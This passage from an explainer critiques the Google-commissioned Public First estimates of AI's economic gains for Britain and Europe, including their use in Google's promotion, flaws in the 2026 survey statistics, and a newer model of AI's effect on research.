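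Other economists think all of these numbers could be far too low. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe a model from the research group Epoch AI in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Public First assumed only that AI makes the existing workforce faster, but in Epoch AI's model AI workers can multiply, because more output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers, which produce more output. Potlogea and Ho considered the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 far too aggressive, but after they added several obstacles, it still gave 12% growth when AI could do 40% of tasks.

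£400 billion is possible if businesses adopt AI quickly and bottlenecks hardly matter, but the figure would have been more informative as the top of a range.

### Google's part in the reports

Google commissioned the British and European reports. Public First states that Google supplied no additional data and endorses none of the estimates, and it has attached the same disclaimer to later work for the company. Yet Debbie Weinstein, then head of Google in Britain, repeated the £400 billion estimate in the British report's foreword and called it "untapped potential". Matt Brittin, who ran Google in Europe, promoted the €1.2 trillion estimate in *Now is the AI opportunity for Europe* (2023). The disclaimer allows Google to use the figures without having to defend them.

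The British report also contains Google's requests to the government, including "pro-innovation" regulation, a national skills service and a cloud computing service for researchers. These requests become more persuasive as Britain's expected gains from AI grow. This doesn't show that Google influenced the results, and Public First published enough of its method for outsiders to criticise. But nobody funded an estimate of AI's potential costs to match the estimate of potential benefits that Google paid for.

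Google kept using the £400 billion figure. Later, when two-thirds of British workers had still never used generative AI in their jobs, it warned that the country would get only half of that amount unless more of them started, according to Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*. Google was now presenting an uncertain forecast as something Britain could "miss out" on.

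### The 2026 reports

Public First estimated in *Google’s Economic Impact in the UK* (2026) that Google's products supported £140 billion of economic activity in 2025, up from £118 billion in 2023. Both figures cover Google's products as a whole, so they don't measure how much AI has added.

The report's analysis of AI relies mostly on a poll of 5,578 UK adults in March and April 2026. It found that 73% of workers were using AI at work at least once a month, compared with 34% a year earlier. Use has clearly grown fast, but the exact size of the jump is doubtful because the 34% matches Google's earlier figure for workers who had ever used generative AI in their jobs, which is a different measure from monthly use.

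Another of the poll's results is hard to believe. It found that 88% of people had used an AI tool and that 65% had started within the past year. That leaves 23% who started earlier, but in March 2023, 32% told the firm they had used ChatGPT. Even if the 65% refers only to people who use AI, almost nobody would have taken it up between 2023 and 2025. Most likely, many people don't remember when they started.

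The firm sorted people into four groups, from non-users to the 15% it called advanced. Advanced users said AI saved them 7.7 hours a week at work and at home, and beginners said 2.7. These figures are people's own guesses. The comparison is also partly circular, because the firm sorted people partly by the benefits they reported.

Advanced users were also more likely to say they had been promoted, even after Public First controlled for age, education, gender, ethnicity, sector and the size of the business. The firm notes that this association doesn't show that AI caused the promotions. Ambitious people may be keener to try new tools. But one of the report's headings, "Anyone can use AI to get ahead", implies a causal link.

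The report also exaggerates the size of the association. It describes advanced users as 84% more likely to have been promoted, but the 84% refers to the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of other workers were promoted, for example, their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Odds 84% higher would be 0.46, which is a chance of about 31.5%, so advanced users would be a little under 60% more likely to be promoted.

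A chart of Google's AI training has a worse problem. It shows daily AI use in six groups before and after the course, but according to a note underneath, some of the later values are "illustrative", based on words such as "tripled" and "doubled". In three groups the later value is exactly double or triple the earlier one (20% to 40%, 18% to 36% and 10% to 30%), so those values probably weren't measured precisely.

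Public First's *Hong Kong Economic Opportunity Report 2026 Methodology Note* (August 2026) describes a newer version of the firm's model of AI's economic value. Language models still do the sorting, but they sort 51 broad work activities, as in the European report. The main addition is AI's effect on research. The 2023 model counted only faster work, but most economists think new ideas drive long-run growth.

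To estimate this effect, the firm projects the world's research spending to 2040 and treats 60% of it as wages for work that AI can speed up. The extra research joins a stock of knowledge after five years, then loses 13.7% of its value each year as it goes out of date. An extra £100 of research in 2030 would add £100 to the stock in 2035, of which about £48 would be left by 2040. Because of the five-year lag, research that AI speeds up today can add very little to the economy by 2030.

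Public First has also begun to allow for bottlenecks in at least one of its smaller estimates, which covers how much faster start-ups could release new products. That estimate uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computing in which the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If AI doubles the speed of half the work, the job takes three-quarters as long as before.
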